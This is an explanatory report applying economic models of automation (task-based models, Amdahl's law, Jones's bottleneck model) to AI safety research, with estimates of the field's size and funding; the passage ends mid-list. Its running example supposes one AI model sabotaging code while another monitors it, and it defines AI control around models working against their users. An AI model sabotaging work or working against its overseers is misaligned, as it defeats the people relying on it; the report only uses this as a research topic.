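# When AI Complements and When It Replaces Human Researchers: Economic Models Applied to AI Safety Research

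## What does it mean for AI to complement or replace a researcher?

AI systems now automate parts of research, such as writing code, running experiments and drafting papers. AI complements a researcher when more of it makes the researcher's work worth more. It replaces a researcher (economists say it substitutes for one) when more of it makes that work worth less or lets an employer do without it. One AI system can do both to the same person, because a research job consists of many tasks and AI does some of them much better than others.

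Economists have built several models of when AI mainly complements researchers and when it mainly replaces them. The models apply to any kind of research, but this report applies them to AI safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. The field is small, and it studies the same technology that may automate it.

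### Research as a pipeline of tasks

A task is one step of research that a lab can assign to a person or a machine. The research pipeline is the sequence of tasks from choosing a question to publishing a checked result. Suppose a small team wants to know how often one AI model misses deliberate sabotage when it monitors the code another model writes. The study takes 100 researcher-days, where a researcher-day is one day of work by one skilled person.

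| Task | Researcher-days | What the team does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the question | 10 | Decides that missed sabotage is worth measuring and that nobody has measured it well |
| Design | 10 | Picks the models, defines sabotage, plans the comparisons |
| Implementation | 40 | Writes the test environment and the scoring code |
| Running and monitoring experiments | 15 | Launches runs, notices failures, restarts |
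| Interpreting and checking | 20 | Reads transcripts, rules out bugs and rival explanations |
| Writing | 5 | Drafts and revises the paper |

These numbers are invented, and a theoretical project would look quite different. If AI did all of the implementation and nothing else, the automated share (the fraction of research tasks that AI can perform) would be 40%, measured in days. The AI would then do 40 researcher-days of work per study.

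Other divisions of the pipeline are possible. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, split science into four stages: generating a question, generating an idea that might answer it, generating a design, and testing. Their example is drug discovery. A question arises because no known small molecule binds to a malfunctioning protein. The idea stage marks out a set of molecules that might bind, the design stage proposes particular candidates, and the testing stage measures whether they do. Each stage has its own productivity, and the four multiply:

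ω = α × β × γ × δ

The flow of new ideas equals ω, the productivity of science as a whole, times the stock of existing ideas times the number of scientists. If an AI tool doubles productivity in design, the flow of new ideas doubles, but the gain disappears if testing then becomes half as productive.

Under this division, testing takes up 75 of the 100 days in the sabotage study. But the days spent on each stage are added together, whereas the stage productivities are multiplied. Cutting implementation from 40 days to 4 shortens the study from 100 days to 64, while a tenfold gain in one stage of the product formula multiplies output by ten. The effect of AI making one part of research ten times better therefore depends on which description fits that part.

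Improving the idea stage also has diminishing returns. A stock of A ideas allows 2^A − 1 combinations, far more than any team could examine. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the team searches a number of combinations proportional to A and finds a usable idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−βA). While p is small, it rises almost proportionally with β. Doubling βA from 0.1 to 0.2 raises p from about 9.5% to 18%, but doubling it from 2 to 4 raises p only from about 86% to 98%. A team that nearly always finds a usable idea therefore gains little from a better idea generator, and its progress depends mainly on the other stages.

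Agrawal and colleagues expect people to stay in the process because of their judgment, roughly the ability to see what matters about a situation, practically and morally. One of their examples comes from the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, who studied which features of a defendant's face predict a judge's decision on pre-trial detention. An algorithm altered mug shots step by step to raise the predicted chance of release. Human evaluators then compared the resulting pairs and named the differences, and the two that stood out were how well-groomed and how full-faced the defendant was. Arriving at a hypothesis that anyone could state required both the algorithm, which produced the pairs, and the evaluators, who put the differences into words. Agrawal and colleagues assume, rather than show, that people will keep an edge in judgment over a horizon of about ten years, and they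 do not rule out that AI will eventually acquire it.

### Complements and substitutes with two inputs

The marginal product of researchers is the extra research output a lab gains by adding one more researcher. Two inputs are complements when an increase in one raises the marginal product of the other, and substitutes when it lowers the marginal product of the other, or the demand for it.

Suppose that in the sabotage study, only AI can do the implementation and only people can do the other 60 days of work. A lab has 600 researcher-days a year and 200 days' worth of AI labor. Its people could handle ten studies, but it has only enough AI labor for five, so it finishes five, and another researcher would add nothing. If AI labor rises to 800 days' worth, enough for twenty studies, the lab finishes ten, and every further 60 researcher-days yield one more study. The extra AI labor raises a researcher's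 marginal product from zero to one study per 60 days of work, which makes the two inputs complements.

Suppose instead that AI can do all six tasks exactly as well as a person. A day of work by either then produces a hundredth of a study, no matter how much of the other the lab has, so adding AI does not lower a researcher's marginal product. But the lab will still stop hiring researchers if a researcher-day costs $1,000 and the same work from AI costs $50. The definition of a substitute therefore has to include demand as well as marginal product.

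Most work lies between these two extremes. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. It is the percentage by which a lab raises its ratio of AI labor to human labor when AI labor becomes one percent cheaper relative to human labor. An elasticity of zero means the lab must use the two in fixed proportions, as in the first case above, and an infinite elasticity means they are fully interchangeable. The table shows a lab that begins by spending half its budget on people and half on AI labor, after which AI labor becomes ten times cheaper while wages and the total budget stay the same.

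| Elasticity of substitution | AI labor used per researcher | Share of budget going to people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 76% |
| 1 | 10 times as much | 50% |
| 2 | 100 times as much | 9% |

With a fixed budget and fixed wages, the number of people employed is proportional to the last column. Cheaper AI labor therefore leads to more hiring when the elasticity is below one and less when it is above one. For this reason, "complements" from here on means tasks with an elasticity below one. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti also treat tasks as complements in a 2026 model of automation across the whole economy, so the slowest-improving tasks hold back output. The product formula that Agrawal and colleagues use has an elasticity of exactly one between stages, which is the boundary between the two cases. The formula is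 somewhat more favorable to AI than their text, which heavily emphasizes bottlenecks.

### Three outcomes that can move apart

People who ask whether AI will replace researchers may have any of three quantities in mind. One is the value of an additional researcher, meaning the marginal product. Another is the number of researchers employed. The last is the labor share of the research budget, the fraction of spending that pays people and not machines or computing power. A simple identity ties the second to the third:

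researchers employed = labor share × budget ÷ annual cost of a researcher

A hypothetical lab has a budget of $2.4 million a year. Each researcher costs $200,000 a year and works 200 days. At first, each study takes 100 researcher-days ($100,000) and $20,000 of computing. AI then takes over implementation, which had taken 40 of those days, for $20,000 per study. Computing costs stay the same. Each study now costs $100,000, of which $60,000 goes to people.

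| | Studies a year | Studies per extra researcher | Researchers employed | Labor share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 20 | 2.0 | 10 | 83% |
| With AI, same budget | 24 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 60% |
| With AI, budget doubled | 48 | 3.3 | 14.4 | 60% |

(The second column assumes that the extra researcher gets the AI labor and computing to go with the job.)

In the middle row, each researcher is two-thirds more productive, but the lab employs fewer of them. In the bottom row, employment has risen by 44%, even though people receive a smaller share of the money. One could correctly report that AI has made this lab's researchers more valuable, that it has eliminated jobs, or that money is moving from people to machines. The last two rows differ only because of the budget, so who sets the budget, and in response to what, matters as much as anything about the technology.

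### How many people do AI safety research

The technical side of the field includes training methods that make models behave as intended, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluations of dangerous abilities, and AI control (finding ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its users). The non-technical side covers policy, governance and advocacy.

The best recent count of people working on AI safety, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work as of September 2025, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Adding up the organizations on the technical list gives about 90 people at four large AI developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta), about 130 in university groups and about 50 in government bodies. The other 330 or so work at nonprofits, startups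 and small independent groups. McAleese used an AI search tool to find the organizations, then estimated their staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, so each entry is an informed guess.

The total is probably too low. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group that McAleese put at 10 people, counted about 18 there and added that many academics do safety research without belonging to an organization that uses the label. Another reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy, noticed that McAleese's figures for past years rise with each revision and inferred that the current technical figure might be 50 to 100% short. But McAleese had also changed the method in a way that inflates the early years, which weakens that inference. McAleese also overcounted in places. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed at 25 people,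 thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

The company figures seem to show the largest gap. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated the number of safety staff at AI companies. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of that column, gives the number as about 373 out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where McAleese had counted 25 across both lists. This eightfold difference is more likely due to what each of them counted than to half a year of hiring, since McAleese included only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability and judged their size partly from published research.

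Replacing McAleese's company entries with Olson's figure would raise the total from 1,100 to nearly 1,400. A fair guess for late 2026 seems to be 1,500 to 2,500 people, allowing for the missing academics and for growth since those counts (McAleese's fitted rate for technical staff is 21% a year).

### Who pays for it

Hardly any of this work is funded by sales. A few startups on McAleese's list have customers, but most safety researchers work within a budget that someone else sets in advance. At an AI company, management decides how much to give the safety teams. In government, a ministry or legislature sets the budget. McAleese's lists give headcounts of 75 at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

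AI safety nonprofits get their funding mostly from philanthropy. Redwood Research, which works on AI control, runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). One of the OpenAI Foundation's three initial priority programs, "AI Resilience", includes technical work on reducing AI's risks.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service. Credits like these cannot pay salaries, so they lower the labor share of a project's budget, though they may well raise the marginal product of the people working on it.

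When a product becomes cheaper to make, a firm can cut its price, sell more and perhaps hire. If studies become cheaper, a safety team on a fixed grant gets more of them, as in the middle row of the lab example, but it will employ more people only if its funders respond by giving more.

Funders may give more for reasons unrelated to the cost of a study. According to Stan, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole if both Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) reports that Anthropic had done so by late November. Chen also suspects that the field's existing large donors, and the AI company employees who give to it, hold much of their wealth in AI. In October Chen asked several people who know the field how likely the leading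 AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One passed on an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude but would have guessed higher. After a fall of that size, many safety organizations would have to lay off staff, even if their researchers and AI tools complemented each other well.

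## What happens to demand for people when machines take over some tasks?

Economists usually study automation with a task-based model, which treats production as a list of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. They use it to work out who does which tasks and how pay and employment change when machines improve. In the lab example above, AI took over implementation and people kept the other five tasks. Economists can use the model to explain that division and identify when it would change.

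### How tasks pass from people to machines

Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, analyzes inventions that save labor but require more capital (machines and equipment). Only countries with high productivity adopt them. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, explain this through wages, since a producer buys a machine only if the workers it replaces cost more. People in the remaining tasks then work with more capital, which raises their marginal product and their wages. Higher wages make the next machine worth buying. In the 1998 model, labor's share of the economy's income falls to zero in the long run, which fits badly with measured shares of around two-thirds. Nakamura and Zeira therefore add a steady supply of new tasks for people, the source of what economists call the reinstatement effect.

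Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, asked which tasks computers would take. They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules. In their model, computers are perfect substitutes for people in routine tasks, and routine and nonroutine work combine with an elasticity of one:

output = (routine labor + computers)^(1−β) × (nonroutine labor)^β

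As computers get cheaper, routine work pays less, while nonroutine work becomes more productive because workers have more routine input to draw on. For example, a lawyer does better legal research with a comprehensive bibliographic search. US data from 1960 to 1998 fit this fairly well. From the 1970s on, people did less routine work and more nonroutine analysis and communication, and the shift was concentrated in industries that were computerizing fast.

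The line that Autor and colleagues drew has not held. Their examples of nonroutine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a check, and machines now do both. But the model can do without the line. In the version by Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, the only thing that matters is cost. Each task goes to whoever can complete it most cheaply, whether that is a machine or one of several groups of workers:

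cost of a task = the lowest of (machine cost, wage ÷ productivity) across machines and groups of workers

To replace a researcher at a task, AI therefore has to deliver the same result for less money, but it does not have to do the task better or in the same way.

In the 100-day sabotage study, a researcher costs $1,000 per day. Suppose AI can do a day's worth of implementation for $500. A day's worth of running experiments or of writing costs $1,500 with AI, because it needs many attempts, and a day's worth of interpreting and checking costs $15,000. AI cannot choose the question or design the study at any price. The lab therefore uses AI for implementation, at $20,000 per study, and researchers for everything else.

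### The displacement effect and the productivity effect

Automation changes the demand for people in two ways. The displacement effect is the fall in demand when machines take over their tasks. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for people in the remaining tasks because output has become cheaper. In the simplest case that Acemoglu and colleagues analyze, no group of workers can move into another group's tasks, and the effect on a group's wage is

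% change in wage = (1/λ) × (% change in output − % of the group's tasks lost)

where λ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which they assume is below one. If a group loses 4% of its tasks, output rises by 1% and λ is 0.5, its wage falls by 6%.

Everyone in that model keeps working, and wages do the adjusting. A single lab has to pay roughly the going wage, so it adjusts the number of people instead:

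change in researcher-days = −(days people used to spend on the automated tasks) + (extra studies × human days per study)

The lab had a budget of $2.4 million and ten researchers, who spent 800 days a year on implementation and 1,200 on everything else. Once AI does the implementation, the lab no longer needs those 800 days of researchers' work, whatever the AI costs. The amount of work added on the other tasks depends heavily on the AI's price. If a day's worth of AI implementation costs $950, only slightly less than a person, each study becomes $2,000 cheaper. The lab can then afford 20.3 studies instead of 20, which adds about 20 days of work on the other tasks. At $500, the increase is 240 days, and at $50 it is 556.

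Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), call the first kind "so-so" automation: the machine is just good enough to get the job, so it displaces people without making output much cheaper. In *Tasks at work*, the productivity gain equals the automated tasks' share of total cost multiplied by

(1 − r^(λ−1)) ÷ (1 − λ)

where r is the human cost of the task divided by the machine cost. If the lab must use tasks in fixed proportions (λ = 0), this is simply the fraction of the old cost that it saves, which is 5% at $950 and 95% at $50. The displacement is identical in the two cases.

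Even free AI would not bring this lab back to ten researchers. The lab could then afford 30 studies a year, and the extra studies would add 600 days of human work, but automation removed 800. Employment falls because the budget is fixed and, as Acemoglu and Restrepo show, automation always reduces the labor share. To keep all ten people busy, the lab would have to complete 33 studies a year, which would require its funder to raise the budget by 64% if AI costs $950 a day, but only by 14% if it costs $50.

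The outlook is better across a whole economy. Acemoglu and colleagues find that automation always raises the average wage if markets are competitive, machines are available in any quantity at a constant cost, and doubling all inputs doubles output. A particular group can still lose if automation mainly displaces its members, they cannot easily move into other groups' tasks, and the cost savings are small. The model also assumes that every group keeps some tasks that no other group or machine can do. This assumption rules out AI making researchers redundant, so the model offers little evidence about whether that could eventually happen.

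The evidence for displacement is good, though it comes from other kinds of work. Acemoglu and colleagues compared 500 groups of US workers, defined by characteristics such as education, age and gender, between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups and its hours per person by 8.2%. These figures do not show how much worse off the workers were in absolute terms, because a comparison between groups cannot detect a productivity effect that all of them share. Restrepo's survey of the wider empirical literature also found broad qualitative support for the displacement effect.

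### Wider automation and better machines

AI can improve by taking over more tasks or by doing its existing tasks more cheaply. Acemoglu and colleagues treat these as different technologies because they affect workers differently. Automating more tasks moves work away from people. Improving machines at tasks they already do displaces nobody, so only the productivity effect remains, and all wages rise. If tasks are complements, the labor share rises too.

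The table follows the lab through both kinds of change, with the budget, wages and computing cost per study held constant.

| What AI does, and its price per day's worth of work | Human days per study | Cost per study | Studies a year | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 100 | $120,000 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Implementation ($950) | 60 | $118,000 | 20.3 | 6.1 |
| Implementation ($500) | 60 | $100,000 | 24.0 | 7.2 |
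| Implementation ($50) | 60 | $82,000 | 29.3 | 8.8 |
| Implementation ($50), running and writing ($150) | 40 | $65,000 | 36.9 | 7.4 |
| Implementation ($25), running and writing ($75), interpreting and checking ($750) | 20 | $57,500 | 41.7 | 4.2 |

From the second row to the fourth, AI gets cheaper at a task it already does, and the lab hires more people. This is the case where an elasticity below one favors employment. In the last two rows, AI takes over more tasks, and the lab needs fewer people even though it finishes more studies.

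A new general-purpose model usually does both at once. If AI becomes ten times cheaper at everything, the lab moves from the third row to the fifth, because AI can now do a day's worth of running experiments or writing for $150 and people no longer do it. Cheaper implementation alone would have raised employment from 7.2 to 8.8 researchers, but the wider automation cancels nearly all of that gain. Suppose the price of AI then halves. This much smaller improvement lowers the cost of interpreting and checking from $1,500 to $750, just below the human cost, and employment falls from 7.4 researchers to 4.2. Employment therefore depends less on how much AI improves than on whether the improvement makes AI cheaper than people at a task that takes up many researcher-days.

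Acemoglu and colleagues describe the same conflict for a whole economy. When machines improve uniformly, output rises, but machines also become more competitive in "marginal" tasks, which people and machines can do at nearly the same cost. Workers with many such tasks gain the least and may end up worse off.

AI can also make people faster at a task they keep. If a coding assistant of negligible cost cuts implementation from 40 researcher-days to 20, a study costs $100,000 and the lab employs 9.6 people, slightly fewer than before, even though AI has not taken over any task. This is why Acemoglu and colleagues warn against assuming that a technology that "augments" workers must raise their wages. When tasks are complements, a faster worker soon does more of one task than the rest of the process can use.

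### How well the model fits research

The productivity effect depends on someone wanting more output once it becomes cheaper. In safety research, that person is usually a funder, not a customer. If the funder still wants 20 studies a year, the lab will need six researchers once AI does the implementation, however cheap the AI is.

Funders might even cut budgets. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) argues that public research spending is politically vulnerable because good outcomes are hard to trace back to it. If academics show that AI can do a large share of their tasks, policymakers may conclude that research needs less money. This risk seems more serious for university groups and government institutes than for nonprofits whose donors think the field is too small.

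It is also unclear what a lab is trying to produce. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) applies the task model to research assistants in economics who hope to enter PhD programs. Lead researchers who want as many papers as possible use AI to automate tasks, and they hire assistants to manage projects. Those who want a few excellent papers use AI to strengthen a small team, and they train assistants to generate ideas. If AI makes all the assistants more productive, they compete harder for the same number of PhD places and may end up worse off. These results are theoretical, but safety research has similar contests for fellowships and conference slots. A doubling of safety papers would overstate the productivity effect if researchers produced much of the extra output only to keep up with rivals.

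Another difficulty is that one person does many tasks. Nakamura and Zeira treat each task as a separate job. They admit that this is a simplification, because a taxi driver also deals with passengers and collects fares, and can lose the job to a self-driving car while still being able to do both. Researchers who do all six tasks in the study are in a better position, because automating one task frees part of their week. Autor and colleagues found that changes in tasks within occupations account for almost half of the shift in demand toward college graduates that their model explains. Similarly, the table's 8.8 researchers could be ten people with a different mix of work, if the funder agrees to pay for them. That works only if the people who wrote the code are also good at reading transcripts and ruling out rival explanations, which a specialist engineer may not be.

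The assumption that fits research worst is probably that automating one task leaves the human work in the others unchanged. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* describes AI as reducing effort on some tasks while expanding verification and creating new work, such as sorting through AI output. In its model, researchers probably work more in total.

Suppose that AI-written code adds ten days of checking to each study. With implementation at $50, a study then takes 70 human days and costs $92,000, and the lab employs 9.1 people instead of 8.8. With implementation at $950, two days of checking would wipe out the saving from using AI, so with ten the lab should go back to writing the code itself. The need for checking therefore protects researchers mainly from so-so automation.

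Total human work per study seems less likely to rise. Checking would have to grow by more than 40 days, and at that point writing the code by hand would take less work. Researchers could still work longer hours overall if, as the paper also predicts, competitors' use of AI raises how much everyone has to produce.

Economists have also extended the task model to research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes several such models, in which the tasks hardest to improve can limit growth even when AI generates ideas. These models mostly treat a task as an amount of work to get done. But in a study, a single unnoticed bug in the scoring code can make the rest of the work useless, so the lab also has to consider how often the cheaper worker makes mistakes.

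## How much can research speed up while some steps stay human?

If AI makes no more mistakes than a careful person would, the speed of research depends on which steps AI takes over and how long the others take. Computer scientists have a formula for this, Amdahl's law, which gives how much faster a whole program runs when only part of it gets faster.

### Amdahl's law

Implementation, running the experiments and writing take 60 days of the 100-day sabotage study. If AI makes these three steps ten times faster, they take 6 days and the whole study takes 46. A researcher doing the study alone then works 2.2 times as fast (100 ÷ 46).

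In general, if a fraction s of the work becomes k times faster,

speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

As k grows, s/k shrinks toward zero and the speedup approaches 1 ÷ (1 − s). With s at 60%, that limit is 2.5, because even if AI did its three steps instantly, the researcher would still spend 40 days on each study.

| Speed of AI on its steps | AI does 60% of the work | AI does 80% (also interprets and checks) | AI does 99% |
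| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twice as fast | 1.43 | 1.67 | 1.98 |
| 10 times | 2.17 | 3.57 | 9.17 |
| 100 times | 2.46 | 4.81 | 50.3 |
| Instant | 2.50 | 5.00 | 100 |

If AI is already ten times faster than a person at 60% of the work, making it a hundred times faster at that work speeds up the research as a whole by only 13%. Keeping AI at tenfold speed but having it also do the interpreting and checking speeds up the research by 64%.

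### Jones's model of AI in research

Amdahl's law leaves out budgets and assumes that each step always takes the same amount of work. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) adds a budget and lets the amount of work vary. He models a lab that splits a fixed budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress it can. "Machines" include AI, microscopes, telescopes and any other research equipment.

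The lab wants to improve some outcome Z, which could be survival from a certain cancer or, in safety research, the share of sabotage attempts that a monitor catches. The production function is

rate of progress = ζ × Z^φ × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ), with θ below zero

where r is the amount of each task that gets done and ζ is a constant. If φ is negative, progress gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. If it is positive, each discovery makes the next one easier. On a human task, r is the number of people times their productivity. On a machine task, it is the amount of machinery times its productivity at that task. People can do every task and machines only some, and each task goes to whichever is cheaper, as in the task-based model.

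The effect of AI depends on three parameters:

- the automated share, a
- machine productivity, M, an average over the tasks that machines do, weighted toward those they do worst
- the strength of bottlenecks, θ

When θ = 1, the formula takes an ordinary average, so being very good at one task makes up for being bad at another. When θ = −1, it takes a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest values. As θ falls toward minus infinity, only the task done worst counts. The elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − θ), is 0.5 for the harmonic mean and falls to zero in the last case.

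In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2026) described a lab that has a productivity of one at every task and then becomes infinitely productive at half of them. The harmonic mean of one and infinity is two, so the lab only doubles its output.

The lab's best split of its budget gives people

labor share = 1 ÷ (1 + [a ÷ (1 − a)] × C^(θ/(1−θ)))

where C is the amount of work a dollar buys from machines, on average over their tasks, divided by the amount it buys from people. Since θ is negative, so is the exponent on C. As in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the labor share therefore rises when machines improve at the tasks they already do (C rises) and falls when they take over more tasks (a ÷ (1 − a) grows).

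In most of his examples, Jones assumes that machines do half of the tasks and receive a third of the budget, because labor accounts for around two-thirds of research spending in US and OECD statistics. With a harmonic mean, this implies that C is 4, since 1 ÷ (1 + 1/√4) is two-thirds. The table starts from these values, and each cell gives the rate of progress as a multiple of the starting rate, with the labor share in parentheses. The ceilings in the last column are Jones's, and the other figures follow from his formulas.

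| Human tasks that machines take over | Machines as good as now | Machines 100 times better | Machines infinitely good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 (67%) | 2.0 (95%) | 2.25 (100%) |
| 25% | 1.2 (55%) | 3.4 (92%) | 4 (100%) |
| 90% | 2.0 (10%) | 59 (51%) | 225 (100%) |

Progress speeds up little if machines improve but take over no new tasks, or if they take over more tasks but are no better than today's. Very large speedups require both. Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold, and in this example that is impossible until machines take over about half of the human tasks. If they take over 60%, they must also become about 100 times better, and if they take over 80%, about 10 times better.

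Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a brilliant AI working at many times human speed. Jones estimates that even this would speed up research less than tenfold if more than half of the research tasks humans do today had to happen away from a computer.

With a fixed budget, employment rises and falls with the labor share. In the top row, the lab employs 43% more people when machines are 100 times better. In the bottom row, it employs 86% fewer with machines of today's quality. Perhaps the most surprising result is in the middle cell of that row. Jones said in the talk that "bottlenecks save labor," and here people still receive half the money even though machines do 95% of all tasks extremely well, because the machines' work has become so cheap.

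For small improvements, a 1% gain in machine productivity speeds up progress by about 1% times the machines' share of the budget. At the starting point, this speedup is a third of a percent. The rule overstates the effect of large gains because the machines' share falls as they improve.

A lot of non-labor research spending goes to buildings, materials and instruments that AI cannot improve, which makes the speedup smaller. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, infinitely good AI at those tasks speeds up progress 1.44 times instead of 2.25 times. Safety labs need few instruments, but their spending on computing has a similar effect. All these multiples also describe only the initial jump. Progress slows again if the easy discoveries run out, and Jones cites evidence that this has happened in the economy as a whole and in computer chips.

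### Why Jones's ceiling can be higher than Amdahl's

With machines taking a third of the budget, Amdahl's law would give a ceiling of 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5, but Jones gets 2.25. His general formula for infinitely good machines is

ceiling = [1 ÷ (h × (1 − s))]^(1 + 1/|θ|)

where s is the machines' initial share of the budget and h is the fraction of human tasks that stay human. If no tasks change hands, h is 1 and the expression in square brackets is exactly Amdahl's ceiling. The exponent makes the difference.

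The ceiling of 2.25 under a harmonic mean is the product of two gains of 1.5 each. First, when machine work becomes free, the lab can move the third of its budget that went to machines over to people, which buys 1.5 times as much of every human task, whatever the value of θ. Second, the lab has unlimited machine work, which can partly make up for scarce human work. If the lab must use tasks in fixed proportions, unlimited machine work can't make up for scarce human work, so only the first gain remains and the ceiling is Amdahl's 1.5.

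Jones describes Amdahl's law as a harmonic mean, which is also right, though somewhat confusing. A lab with θ = −1 that could not move any money would get only the second gain, and its ceiling would again be 1.5.

The sabotage study followed Amdahl's law because every study needed the same 40 days of human work. In practice, if implementation took almost no time, a team might run the experiment in twenty variants instead of two. A consistent result across them could make up for a less careful design or less transcript reading. If this worked as well as a harmonic mean implies, the ceiling on the study's speedup would be 2.5 squared, or 6.25, leaving computing costs aside. Extra variants can probably replace some kinds of checking, but they don't help if they all share a wrong definition of sabotage.

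The next table shows how far the ceiling depends on θ, again starting from machines with a third of the budget.

| θ | Elasticity of substitution | No human tasks taken over | 25% taken over | 90% taken over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minus infinity (Amdahl) | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 15 |
| −2 | 0.33 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 58 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 225 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.4 | 8 | 3,375 |

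At low levels of automation, the speedup is modest and depends little on θ. At 90% automation, the maximum speedup could be 15 or in the thousands, depending on θ.

### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The main estimate of θ comes from Jones and Ahmadpoor (2019), who compared the impact of teams' papers and patents with the citation records of the scientists and inventors on each team. The records of the less-cited members predicted a team's impact better than those of the more-cited members, and that impact was typically close to the harmonic average of the members' individual scores. According to Jones, the estimates covered hundreds of fields, θ was negative in every one, and the median was about −1.

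This is decent evidence that a strong colleague cannot fully make up for a weak one. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because it compares people rather than tasks or machines. Jones acknowledges this and replies that the same principles apply. But coauthors often share a task or cover for each other, whereas extra code can't make up for a missing study design, so tasks may well be harder to substitute for one another than people are. The evidence could also overstate bottlenecks. If well-known researchers save their best ideas for well-known coauthors, mixed teams will do badly for reasons unrelated to bottlenecks. Jones and Ahmadpoor did find that people mostly team up with others whose work has a similar impact.

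Jones also argues from history. Inverting the matrix for a single large regression by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is extremely good at one step of drug design but has not greatly accelerated drug design overall. These cases count against a θ of zero or more, which would let a vast improvement in one important task speed up a field without limit. They are much less useful for distinguishing a θ of −0.5 from one of −2. Jones admits in the talk that it is hard to know how to measure progress in economics.

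A value of −1 therefore seems a reasonable starting guess, and the figure of 225 should not be read as a forecast. Jones suggests a more direct test, which is to vary how much of each task gets done in a benchmark of real research work and measure the effect on the result. One candidate is PaperBench, which breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately gradable tasks. Using it would measure θ in a field close to technical safety research.

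The automated share is easier to assess. Jones expects AI to have its largest effects on work done entirely on a computer, such as developing machine-learning algorithms. Cancer research still needs the wet lab. Most technical safety research is also done on a computer, so fewer of its tasks than in cancer research should require physical work that AI can't do. The tasks that stay human will mostly be those that AI does badly or that people choose to keep.

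### The dispute over AI 2027

The fullest public argument about Amdahl's law in AI research concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. One of its supplements, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), estimates how much each stage of AI would speed up progress in AI software.

| Milestone | Speedup of AI software progress | Years to the next milestone without AI help (median) |
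| --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 (with a 15% chance of none) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 times | |

More than a century of human work would then fit into about one year. Steve Newman objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) that speedups this large are possible only if AI accelerates nearly every detail of the work. AI development also includes cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. An example from the discussion under the post assumes 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI helps little with ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays slow, and the speedup cannot exceed 100 times.

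Kokotajlo and Lifland do account for bottlenecks in their forecast. They assume that a superhuman coder writes code about 100 times faster, but conclude that research speeds up only about five times, because people still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to do next.

The dispute over the later milestones was largely about definitions. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that a "superhuman AI researcher" in this forecast has to match or beat the best people at whatever task would otherwise hold up the work. Even if it were only as good as a person at the ten awkward activities, it would do them 30 times faster. Any remaining limit would have to come from outside the researchers' own work, mainly from computing power.

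Newman accepted this in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But he added that such broadly defined milestones might take longer to reach, and he still doubted that speedups of this size were possible with a nearly fixed supply of computing power, data and human experts. These seem to be the right points to still disagree on. Once AI can do every step as well as the best people, there are no human bottlenecks for Amdahl's law to apply to. Until then the law applies in full, and how long it will take to reach that point remains an open question.

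The other reply to Newman matters more for the period when people still do some of the steps. Amdahl's law assumes that the slow steps stay the same size and that a finished study is worth the same as before. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that neither has to hold. Their fivefold estimate for the superhuman coder comes mostly from ways of getting more out of each experiment:

- concentrating computing power on the most urgent project (1.5 to 3 times)
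- running smaller experiments where possible (1.2 to 2 times)
- catching bugs beforehand and stopping failed runs early (1.2 to 2 times)
- testing more variables at once (1.1 to 1.5 times)

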